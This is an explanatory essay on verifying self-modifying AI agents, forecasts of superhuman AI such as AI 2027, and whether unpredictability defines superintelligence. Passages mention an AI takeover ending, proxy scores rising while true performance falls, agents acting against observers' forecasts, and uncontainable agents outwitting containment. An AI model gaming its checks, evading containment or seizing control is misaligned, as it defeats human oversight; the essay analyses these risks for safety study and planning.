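Language-model agents can now propose changes to their own code and instructions, so researchers are again asking what should approve such changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a statistical check with a fixed error budget. A designer who would accept a 5% chance of ever approving a bad change could allow 2.5% for the first proposal, 1.25% for the second, and so on, and the total would never exceed 5%. Later proposals therefore need much stronger evidence, since the tenth would be allowed only about 0.005%. The system also keeps its underlying model frozen, and the check can only select among behaviours that this model already produces, which makes the successor easier to trust partly by limiting how different it can be.

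Interest in proof has also revived, because language models can write proofs for software to check. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a system should be free to modify itself as long as each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can verify. She demonstrates this with an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. It accepted a rule that gave meaning to expressions that previously had none, and rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result, because that would have changed what existing programs do.

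Nobody has to trust the language model in this arrangement, however clever it is. But the trusted checker stays outside the system and never has to approve its own replacement, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Amin's software project *climber* goes further and lets a system's logical strength increase at each step rather than decrease, with a certificate from an outside language for every step. The outside language can't certify its own soundness, so people still have to trust it for other reasons. Amin lists the theory of repeated steps of this kind among the open questions.

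In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can approve every real improvement and nothing else. This limit applies to tests as well as proofs. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0. Someone proposes a new version that runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check approves it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check is wrong either way, because the new version is no better if approved and is an improvement if rejected. The same argument rules out checks that use random numbers and are right at least two-thirds of the time.

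This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a check that rejects everything never makes a dangerous mistake. A cautious designer can accept only changes with valid proofs and tolerate missing some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return if the check only has to judge a fixed number of proposals by how they behave within a time limit. But the score within the time limit may not be the one that matters. They construct a series of updates in which the tested score rises every time while the true score falls.

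Work on the original tiling problem also continues. An undated working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, builds on a 2025 paper and drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly which action its future self will judge best. It finds that a mistake about this choice carries over into the agent's estimate of the result without growing, so an agent whose mistake is worth at most ε would expect to gain at most ε by changing itself. According to the note, this doesn't guarantee successful tiling, because the mistake must also shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every modification it might consider.

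## Do AI forecasters try to see past superhuman AI?

Vinge doubted that anyone could say much about the world after the singularity, but he was willing to predict when it would arrive. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such things within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave fixed dates in his 1993 essay, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. This is consistent with the event-horizon thesis, which limits only forecasts about life after the arrival. Present-day AI forecasters also try to date the arrival, and many of them go on to forecast what happens afterward.

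### Vinge's dates at the end of 2026

Nobody built a superhuman mind before 2005, so Vinge was right about the early limit. His late limit, 2030, is four years away. He relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cites expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge thought the software would probably take longer than the hardware, so 2030 was rather early for a late limit, given his evidence.

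In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its estimates after AI progress sped up. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the results. The group thinks a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The second milestone is closer to what Vinge meant by superhuman intelligence, since a system could be superb at AI research and poor at much else. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

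The main reason for the revision was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might keep the acceleration from continuing.

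In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier, and AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. He accepts that AI's capabilities are impressive, but says they fall far short of the forecasts that point to imminent superintelligence.

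More data may not settle this soon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts have no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can look at the same figures and still disagree. Vinge's range could turn out to be right, but nobody can yet say so with much confidence.

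### Altman's event horizon

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He then predicts what the coming years will bring, although he should have little to say about them if he meant Vinge's event horizon. He says 2026 will likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. In the 2030s, he expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant".

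Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, Altman's claim is about an intelligence explosion. His essay offers some support for this. He says researchers can already use AI to do AI research faster, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Most of Altman's argument, however, is about accelerating change. He describes progress as an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve". No point on such a curve is special enough to be a horizon, so Altman is mainly using Vinge's vocabulary for Kurzweil's idea. He may also have meant that people can no longer turn back, just as nothing gets back out of a black hole, but he doesn't say so.

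He admits that nobody knows how far beyond the human level AI can go, and says it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. But he expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable", which is close to what Moravec told Vinge in 1982.

Altman's statement about 2026 seems to have come true. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, to 76,000. If the proof stands, it would count as a novel insight by any reasonable definition. But Altman's test was easy because he didn't say how novel an insight had to be. On a generous reading, the program that settled Robbins's question in 1996 had already passed it.

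Altman's forecasts for the 2030s will be harder to grade, because almost any future in which people survive would fit them. He says the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", because people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but will probably be wildly different in other very important ways. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply to his essay, argues that, by default, things will clearly not be fine. Altman does say that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which remains unsolved, by getting AI to act on what people really want over the long term.

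He also runs a company that gains from excitement about AI. The Future of Life Institute advises treating such predictions from insiders with some skepticism, though it notes that Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, have also said superintelligence could be as little as five years away.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which released a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of its co-authors summarises it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and an intelligence explosion takes them past human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and an arms race begins.

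The co-author says there are too many possibilities for anyone to predict which path events will take, and that forecasters can at best describe broad kinds of outcome and ask forgiveness for the surprises. On the scenario's website, the group compares predicting superhuman AI in 2027 to predicting how a third world war would go that year, except that there is even less history to learn from. They still think the attempt is worthwhile, much as armies benefit from rehearsing wars that may never happen.

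The scenario AI 2027 continues past the arrival of superhuman AI. Each step is one plausible development, worked out from the step before. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and its AI takes over. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. As in Bostrom's track hypothesis, the result depends largely on the goals the AI ends up with.

The group had some reason for confidence. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, which his co-author considers remarkably accurate. Some of the predictions were wrong. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he predicted never came. But he wrote the post before ChatGPT existed, when few people outside research had talked to an AI.

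How well the new scenario is doing depends on what you measure. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland said in November 2026 that, if METR's estimates were right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Naam used OpenAI's internal data to look at the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than in the scenario.

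Both could be right, because a company might speed up its research a great deal with AI that handles only short tasks, if enough of the work is made up of them. Neither measurement is very reliable, since METR's range is wide and Naam's comparison covers only a few months. Naam also uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI, while METR's report covers only Anthropic.

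The forecasters' revisions may be more informative. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from around 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that progress would accelerate the way it did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by 15–30% in 2026. If METR is right, a single year in which humans still directed the research badly surprised some of the people who follow this subject most closely.

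Even a perfect record up to late 2027 would be little evidence that a forecast is right about the years after superhuman AI. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same story until then, so both would be equally accurate up to that point, though one would still be badly wrong about what follows. Accurate early predictions do show that the forecasters understand AI companies, and perhaps that they have the timing right. But those predictions are about what human engineers do, and Vinge doubted that people could predict what smarter minds would do.

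### Planning for kinds of challenge

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a less detailed approach in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought. They ask what kinds of decision people will face, without predicting which events will force them to decide. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

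They compare the growth rates of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, and the amount needed to run AI at a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, so the same developers could run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. While AI does little of the world's research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI does as much research as humans do, the total would start growing at something like AI's rate.

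This extrapolates the trends past the threshold, and they could slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some slowing. They think the largest training runs can grow by another factor of 10,000 before electricity and other limits stop them, and that better algorithms might add a factor of 1,000. Over ten years, effective training computation would then grow about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold recently.

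To show what such a pace would mean, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think and hold elections at their usual speed, so they have about a tenth of the usual time for each decision.

The paper sorts the resulting problems into types, including destructive technologies, concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Planners can see that governments should be able to respond faster to a new weapon without knowing which weapon will appear. The list is weakest in the category MacAskill and Moorhouse label "Unknown unknowns". If the event-horizon thesis is right, that category could contain most of what matters, and nobody can prepare for it specifically.

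MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting for superintelligent AI to handle all these problems, because some will arrive before any AI that people can trust with them, and some solutions work only if people adopt them early. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

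An episode in December 2026 gives some support to planning for types of problems. In *AI #197*, Zvi reported that US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after recent advances in codebreaking and cybersecurity, though he had not yet sorted out the details of those advances. Post-quantum codes, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, were available because people had prepared for a type of problem, the failure of existing codes, years before it became urgent. But Zvi also warned in the post that AI will gain capabilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", and a list of problem types doesn't help with a capability that fits none of them.

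### Predicting the speed

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The researchers mostly try to predict how fast AI would improve, and say much less about what it would do.

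Their forecast depends on a number called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. In the simplest models of this kind, the pace of progress is then proportional to

A^(1 − 1/r).

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, progress slows as good ideas become harder to find. If r is 1.5, the pace has risen tenfold by the time software is a thousand times more efficient.

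Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the simple model, a tenfold speed-up would require software to become a million times more efficient if r were 1.2, but only about 130 times more efficient if r were 1.9.

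The estimates of how quickly new ideas run out come from past AI research, which humans did. Applying them to research done by AI assumes that ideas would run out at about the same rate for smarter researchers. Ideas might run out more slowly if superhuman minds found whole approaches that people had missed, or faster if those minds soon used up the easy ideas. Nobody can check this before such minds exist, so Vinge's problem affects even a forecast that only concerns speed.

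The paper also discusses possible obstacles to such rapid progress. A frontier training run can take three months or more. If a year's worth of progress took five weeks, a three-month run would span two and a half years' worth, so developers would have to shorten their runs or keep improving the same model. Experiments might also need ever more computing power. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited evidence suggests that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible.

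Chan and colleagues think AI has not yet sped up research enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Vinge expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. Chan and colleagues want governments to make such a surprise less likely by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving.

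### What a health ministry could use

Suppose a health ministry wants to prepare for artificial pandemics in a world with superhuman AI. What could it learn from each way of forecasting?

Some writers stop forecasting near the point where AI becomes superhuman. The Future of Life Institute says that the future "becomes very hazy" past a certain level of AI. This may be an honest report of what people know, but the ministry can't plan with it. Others combine this caution with confident predictions. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects superintelligent AI to behave in ways that people couldn't begin to understand. It also forecasts that such AI would solve robotics and set off an industrial explosion. The two claims are compatible, just as people can predict that a chess engine will win without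 predicting its moves, but the forecast needs its own evidence about the AI's goals and what might stop it.

A scenario like *AI 2027* would give the ministry something to rehearse. Officials could work through a fictional outbreak month by month and discover that nobody has authority to close the airports. But they would be wrong to treat the story as likely. If it has 15 turning points, each with an 80% chance of going as written, the whole story has about a 3.5% chance of happening as written.

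Forecasters have published far more numbers about when superhuman AI will arrive than about what follows. A ministry might prefer a conditional probability, such as the chance of an artificial pandemic by 2032 if AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The AI Futures Project's estimates for 2027 are also conditional, because they assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The same forecasters are calling for such a slowdown, and if it happened, a late arrival wouldn't show that their estimates had been wrong.

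Constraints may be the most useful to the ministry. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. This is true whatever goals a superhuman AI has, and the ministry can act on it now by building factories and training staff. However, it is a fact about present-day vaccines, not a law of physics. Researchers have already worked on vaccines that spread between animals on their own. A superhuman AI might make one that is safe for people, or protect them in a way nobody at the ministry had considered.

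## Is unpredictability a good definition of superhuman intelligence?

Vinge defined the singularity by the arrival of superhuman minds and treated unpredictability as a consequence. Some people who took up the idea made unpredictability part of the definition. The simplest version for a single mind would call it superhuman if people can't predict what it will do. A good definition would cover every superhuman mind and nothing else.

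### Unpredictable things that aren't intelligent

Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, yet a die has no intelligence. Limiting the definition to agents, which act to achieve goals, doesn't solve the problem, because agents can roll dice too. Someone who numbered her legal chess moves and picked one by rolling dice would be very hard to predict, but she would lose to almost anyone who knew how to play.

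Pinball is unpredictable for a different reason. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked out how quickly prediction fails in a simplified version of the game. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk, it meets the curved surface at an angle that is off by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that error. By the time the ball has travelled to the next disk, its path is off by at least

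L × 2d/R = 5d.

After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm, which is enough to turn a hit in the centre of a disk into a miss. Starting with a smaller error wouldn't help much, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Better instruments extend the prediction by only a few bounces. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error passes 2 cm on the fourth bounce, and making the camera a thousand times more accurate delays this to the eighth. Heninger thinks a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but it would meet the same limit at about twelve, so the ball eventually becomes unpredictable to any observer, however intelligent.

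Some programs are hard to predict even though their rules are simple enough for a child to learn and involve no chance or measurement. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111. Nobody has found a general way to get the number of steps without going through them. If no shortcut exists, the process is computationally irreducible, the property Yampolskiy borrowed from Wolfram to argue that superhuman AI would be unpredictable.

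Physicists have found an even stricter limit on prediction in collections of quantum particles and in systems such as swirling ocean currents. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary mind that knows the exact state of the world and calculates the future from it. Chaos would make the demon's predictions fail if its knowledge were slightly imperfect, but undecidability limits it even with perfect knowledge, because no method of calculation can answer every question about what such a system will eventually do. An ocean current can therefore be unpredictable to the demon without being more intelligent than it.

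Finally, an agent with goals can surprise people and still be worse than they are at achieving those goals. Arbital points out that a program might search options that humans find hard to think about and still be less competent overall, and suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior fit this description. The evolutionary algorithm that turned a circuit board into a radio is a good example, since human engineers were still better at designing radios.

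### Adding reliable success

An obvious fix to the definition is to call a mind superhuman if people can't predict its moves but can be confident that it will succeed. This turns Vingean uncertainty into a definition. It excludes the woman who picks her chess moves by rolling dice, because she loses.

Defining superhuman intelligence by unpredictability doesn't exclude bacteria. Doctors often can't predict which mutation will protect bacteria from a new antibiotic, but they have learned to expect that one eventually will. In his 1998 replies, Vinge remarked that one could argue that bacteria rule the Earth. He also thought that people might mistake a superhuman creation for another force of nature. Observers who judged only by whether something succeeds in ways they can't predict could make the opposite mistake and take a force of nature for an intelligence.

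The revised definition also covers a machine that opens a safe by trying all 10,000 four-digit codes in a random order. Nobody can predict which code it will try next, but at one code per second, it will open the safe within two hours and 47 minutes.

One way to exclude such cases is to require that an agent be unpredictable because of its intelligence. Arbital defines Vingean unpredictability this way, as the kind that arises when an agent is smarter than the people watching it. The term is useful for describing an agent whose intelligence people have already established, but it would be circular as a definition of superhuman intelligence, because people would have to know that the agent was smarter than they were before applying it.

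The repaired definition also leaves out minds it should include. A superhuman chess engine playing an equally strong engine can't be relied on to win. According to AI Impacts, simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages do after about ten days, so even a superhuman forecaster would often be wrong about whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

Both examples suggest comparing an agent with people who attempt the same task. The chess engine would do better against its rival than any human would, and the forecaster might do slightly better than any meteorologist. But if a definition already requires an agent to outperform the best humans, also requiring unpredictability can only exclude superhuman agents that are predictable.

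### Superhuman but predictable

A person who knows noughts and crosses can often predict a perfect player, but Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* doesn't count perfect play as superhuman in a game that people can also play perfectly.

Nim is more interesting because most people don't know how to play it perfectly. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With heaps of three, four and five, the only winning move is to take two from the heap of three. A machine that knows the method will beat almost anyone who doesn't. A person who learns the method can predict the machine's winning moves, but she can also make them herself, so the machine is no longer better than she is. The same argument applies to Deep Blue, and it means that predictable superhuman agents are hard to find where the only skill is choosing the right move.

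Superhuman performance that is still predictable is easier to find where speed matters. A calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, which is superhuman in that domain, but a person with a pencil and a few minutes can predict every digit of the answer.

Forced moves cause a smaller problem. When a chess engine is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. The engine is still superhuman on that turn, so the definition would have to cover a long series of choices. Even then, it isn't clear how many of them must be unpredictable, since someone could in theory predict almost 99% of an engine's moves and still lose nearly every game to it.

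An agent that explains itself is a harder case for this definition. Suppose a superhuman surgical robot writes out every operation the day before, answers the staff's questions, and then does exactly what it has written. The staff can predict every cut, but none of them could have written the plan, and more patients survive than under any human surgeon. Sharing its plans doesn't make the robot less than superhuman.

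A defender could say that the staff didn't really predict the operation, because they had read the robot's plan. On this view, the test should be whether they could have predicted the plan before reading it. This saves the definition, but it changes what people are supposed to be unable to do. The staff can foresee the robot's actions once they have read the plan, but they couldn't have thought of the plan themselves.

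Capable agents often have good reasons to be predictable. A careful driver signals before she turns, and a government that wants people to invest publishes its tax rules. Skill can also reduce uncertainty. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the part of the table where the ball moves chaotically. They catch it on the flippers and aim it at ramps, where they know what it will do. Beginners let it bounce between the disks, so their games are harder to predict.

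### Who is predicting, and with what

A definition of superhuman intelligence based on unpredictability has to specify whose predictions count. A toddler can't predict what her parents will do, but this doesn't make them superhuman. Hanson made a similar point in July 1998 to Eugene Leitl, who doubted that anyone could predict a superintelligence. Hanson said that Leitl probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could.

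AI Impacts thinks chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superhuman mind and a human might each be unable to predict the other, and their failures wouldn't show which was smarter.

Unpredictability also depends on the observer's tools. Gamblers ordinarily can't predict where a roulette ball will land. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a wearable computer and used it to time the ball and the wheel. It gave them an expected profit of about 44% on the best number, though the wheel was no simpler than before. If unpredictability defined superhuman intelligence, an AI could likewise stop counting as superhuman because somebody invented a better way to examine its internal workings, even though it was exactly as capable as before.

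The answer also depends on how detailed the prediction is. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but in 6,000 rolls there is a roughly 95% chance of getting between about 940 and 1,060 sixes. Hanson told Leitl that people can still predict a system to some extent when they can't predict it perfectly. AI Impacts adds that in some chaotic systems the long-run averages themselves change unpredictably, so making a prediction less detailed doesn't always help.

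Whether an agent looks predictable depends on how finely its behavior is described. Any agent looks unpredictable in enough detail, and people can't predict even the exact shape of their own next signature. A superhuman mind is predictable if the description is coarse enough, since it will presumably obey the laws of physics. The butterfly example from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) suggests a less arbitrary choice, using only the terms that the observer's own model captures. For people, that would be the level of detail on which their decisions depend, such as whether a patient will survive the robot's surgery rather than where it will cut next.

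A usable test would have to settle these matters beforehand. It would record:

- who is making the forecasts, what they know about the subject, and whether they work alone or together;
- how long they have and which tools they may use, including copies of the agent and its own explanations;
- whether they are forecasting an exact action, a kind of action or a result;
- the probability they give to each possibility, in writing, before the agent acts and without the agent seeing it;
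- how well the same people predict a human expert and an agent that acts at random;
- how well the agent performs compared with the best humans.

The comparisons are essential because surprise alone does not show which player is strongest. Suppose forecasters typically give a probability of 25% to the move a grandmaster then makes, 10% to the move an engine makes, and 5% to the move a random player makes. The surprise is then 2 bits for the grandmaster, 3.3 for the engine and 4.3 for the random player. Ranking the players by surprise would put the random player first. The game results would show that the engine is the strongest, but they would do so without any forecasts.

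Keeping the forecasts secret matters because even a simple device can make a revealed prediction wrong. If a lamp is wired to do the opposite of whatever anyone announces, every announced prediction about it will be wrong. An agent that reads its observers' forecasts could also act against them without being particularly clever.

### Bostrom's objection

In a 1997 message to the Extropians list, Bostrom objected to this definition on practical grounds. He suggested calling the point where prediction fails "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for a very rapid change, whether or not people could predict the result. He hoped the new name would make people less likely to use the idea as an excuse to stop thinking.

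In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom began by asking what people would say if superhuman minds arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the future turned out to be fairly predictable. They could say that no singularity had happened, or that one had happened and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question but thought it worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

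His main complaint was that making unpredictability a defining feature "does tend to create a mental block". He pointed out that the claim means people can't know anything useful about the world after the singularity, which is stronger than saying they know little about it. He therefore thought that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend a billion pounds on making superhuman AI safer. If officials think the chance of a good outcome is 50% with or without the spending, they should spend the money on something else. If they think the spending would raise the chance to 51%, it could be one of the best purchases any government has ever made. Officials need very little foresight to justify the spending, but if the strong claim is true, they can't have even that.

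Bostrom also thought that people could already make some predictions with reasonable confidence, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion that people have found no alien civilisations because those civilisations are too strange to interact with. This is another problem with building unpredictability into a definition. If people can't predict anything about how superhuman minds behave, they can't treat the presence or absence of visible alien civilisations as evidence for or against the existence of such minds.

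The evidence for a mental block is mostly anecdotal. Hanson and Sandberg had both met people who used the idea to end discussions, but Vinge held a strong version of it and went on speculating for decades. The argument about steering is better because it depends on logic rather than on how people react. People choose their definitions, so it is fair to reject one because it makes planning harder, though that would not be a good reason to reject a factual claim.

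Some writers think planners can do without prediction. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, for example, call predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for nanotechnology. Bostrom discusses their paper in his later essay *The Future of Humanity* and rejects giving up prediction altogether as misguided. A town that builds a fire station is predicting that some houses will burn and that firefighters will be able to help, even though it hasn't predicted which houses.

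### What the definition offers planners

The best defence of the definition is that it describes what superhuman intelligence would mean for the people who have to live with it. Officials guarding against an agent may not care how it scores on a test. They can block its harmful actions if they can predict them, however brilliant the agent is. Once it becomes unpredictable, they have to switch to protections that work whatever it does, such as limiting what it can reach and avoiding irreversible decisions.

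On this view, it doesn't matter that the definition depends on the observer. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on who eats it, and vets still find it useful to know that chocolate can kill a dog. In 1998 Vinge explained "singularity" in a similar way, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. Such a failure is a reason to replace the model rather than give up on modelling.

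Vinge also treated unpredictability in software as a warning sign of the singularity. He described a future in which superhuman minds never arrive because software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so a thousandfold improvement in computers helps only three times as much as a tenfold one. He would bet on that future if engineers kept building large systems by deterministic methods, but would expect the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology. He thought people would accept such systems even where lives were at stake, because they had long trusted animals with their lives.

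Developers now train their most powerful AI systems instead of writing out what those systems should do, so the sign Vinge described, unpredictability, has appeared. It doesn't prove that a system is superhuman, since dogs are unpredictable too. The defence of the definition has the same weakness. Officials should put similar limits on a badly made machine that behaves erratically, so unpredictability is a useful mark of things that need those limits, but only some of those things are superhuman minds.

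Unpredictability may also be noticed too late, because people usually discover that they can't predict an agent when one of their predictions fails. *Advanced agent properties* warns that people may need to solve a safety problem before an AI first acquires the ability that causes it.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Cognitive uncontainability is a more careful version of the same idea. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't imagine or search all of its options. This always depends on the domain and the observer. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but not in the physical room, where it has no way to knock over the board.

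Suppose a locksmith in 1890 keeps a key in a locked wooden box so that nobody can copy its shape. A rival pays the carpenter who made the box to give it a false bottom. This is an example of ordinary uncontainability, because the locksmith never thought of the trick but would have seen at once that it could work if somebody had suggested it.

Now suppose the rival plans to photograph the key through the closed lid. In 1890 the locksmith would have dismissed the plan as nonsense, because Wilhelm Röntgen did not discover X-rays until 1895. He went on to photograph metal weights inside a wooden box. Arbital calls this problem strong uncontainability. People in the eleventh century would have had the same problem with the sketch of an air conditioner.

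The two kinds call for different precautions. The locksmith could have guarded against the false bottom by asking more people how they would steal the key, but asking every burglar in the country wouldn't have helped against X-rays. People also can't safely assume a low limit on how well a strongly uncontainable agent could do. Arbital compares them to someone in the tenth century trying to work out the limits of twentieth-century technology.

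Arbital is more careful than the definition because it says that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, but not the reverse. People could test for uncontainability by listing every strategy they could think of and then reading the agent's plans before it carried them out. An unlisted plan that made sense to them on paper would show ordinary uncontainability. An unlisted plan that they expected to fail, but that worked, would show the strong kind. The test could show that an agent is uncontainable but not that it is containable, because its next plan might not be on the list even if every earlier one was.

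Arbital has a related idea called efficiency. An agent is efficient compared with people if they can't predict any mistake it will make, including whether its estimates are too high or too low. KataGo was far better than any human at Go, but it wasn't efficient once people knew about the ring trick, because they could predict that it would be badly overconfident in those positions. Someone who depends on an agent may find it more useful to know whether its errors are predictable than whether its moves are.

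### Defining it by performance

Most other definitions concern what a mind can do. Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's later description of superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many areas, and notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. Arbital's stricter version requires better performance than any human on every cognitive problem. *Advanced agent properties* also allows performance that is only optimal, because in a game like noughts and crosses a human can already play perfectly.

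These definitions handle the earlier problem cases sensibly. Dice and pinballs don't count as superhuman, because they don't outperform anyone. The calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, and the surgical robot is superhuman at surgery whether or not it explains its plans. Forecasters can also try to estimate when machines will reach a given level of performance. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, partly by estimating how long computer hardware would take to match the processing power of the brain. It is hard to see how anyone could make a similar estimate of when people will stop being able to predict a machine.

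Vinge himself once proposed a performance standard. He suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to achieve any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. He accepted Nielsen's examples, from physics and computer science, of clear goals that would remain out of reach.

A performance definition doesn't explain how a machine would become so capable or what it would do next. Wilks complains that Bostrom calls AI dangerous without examining its methods and achievements in detail. Someone also has to judge the performance. In chess the results settle the matter, and a hospital can count how many patients survive. But people might disagree for decades about whether a new constitution was better than any that humans could have written, so a mind could be superhuman at such work long before they agreed that it was.
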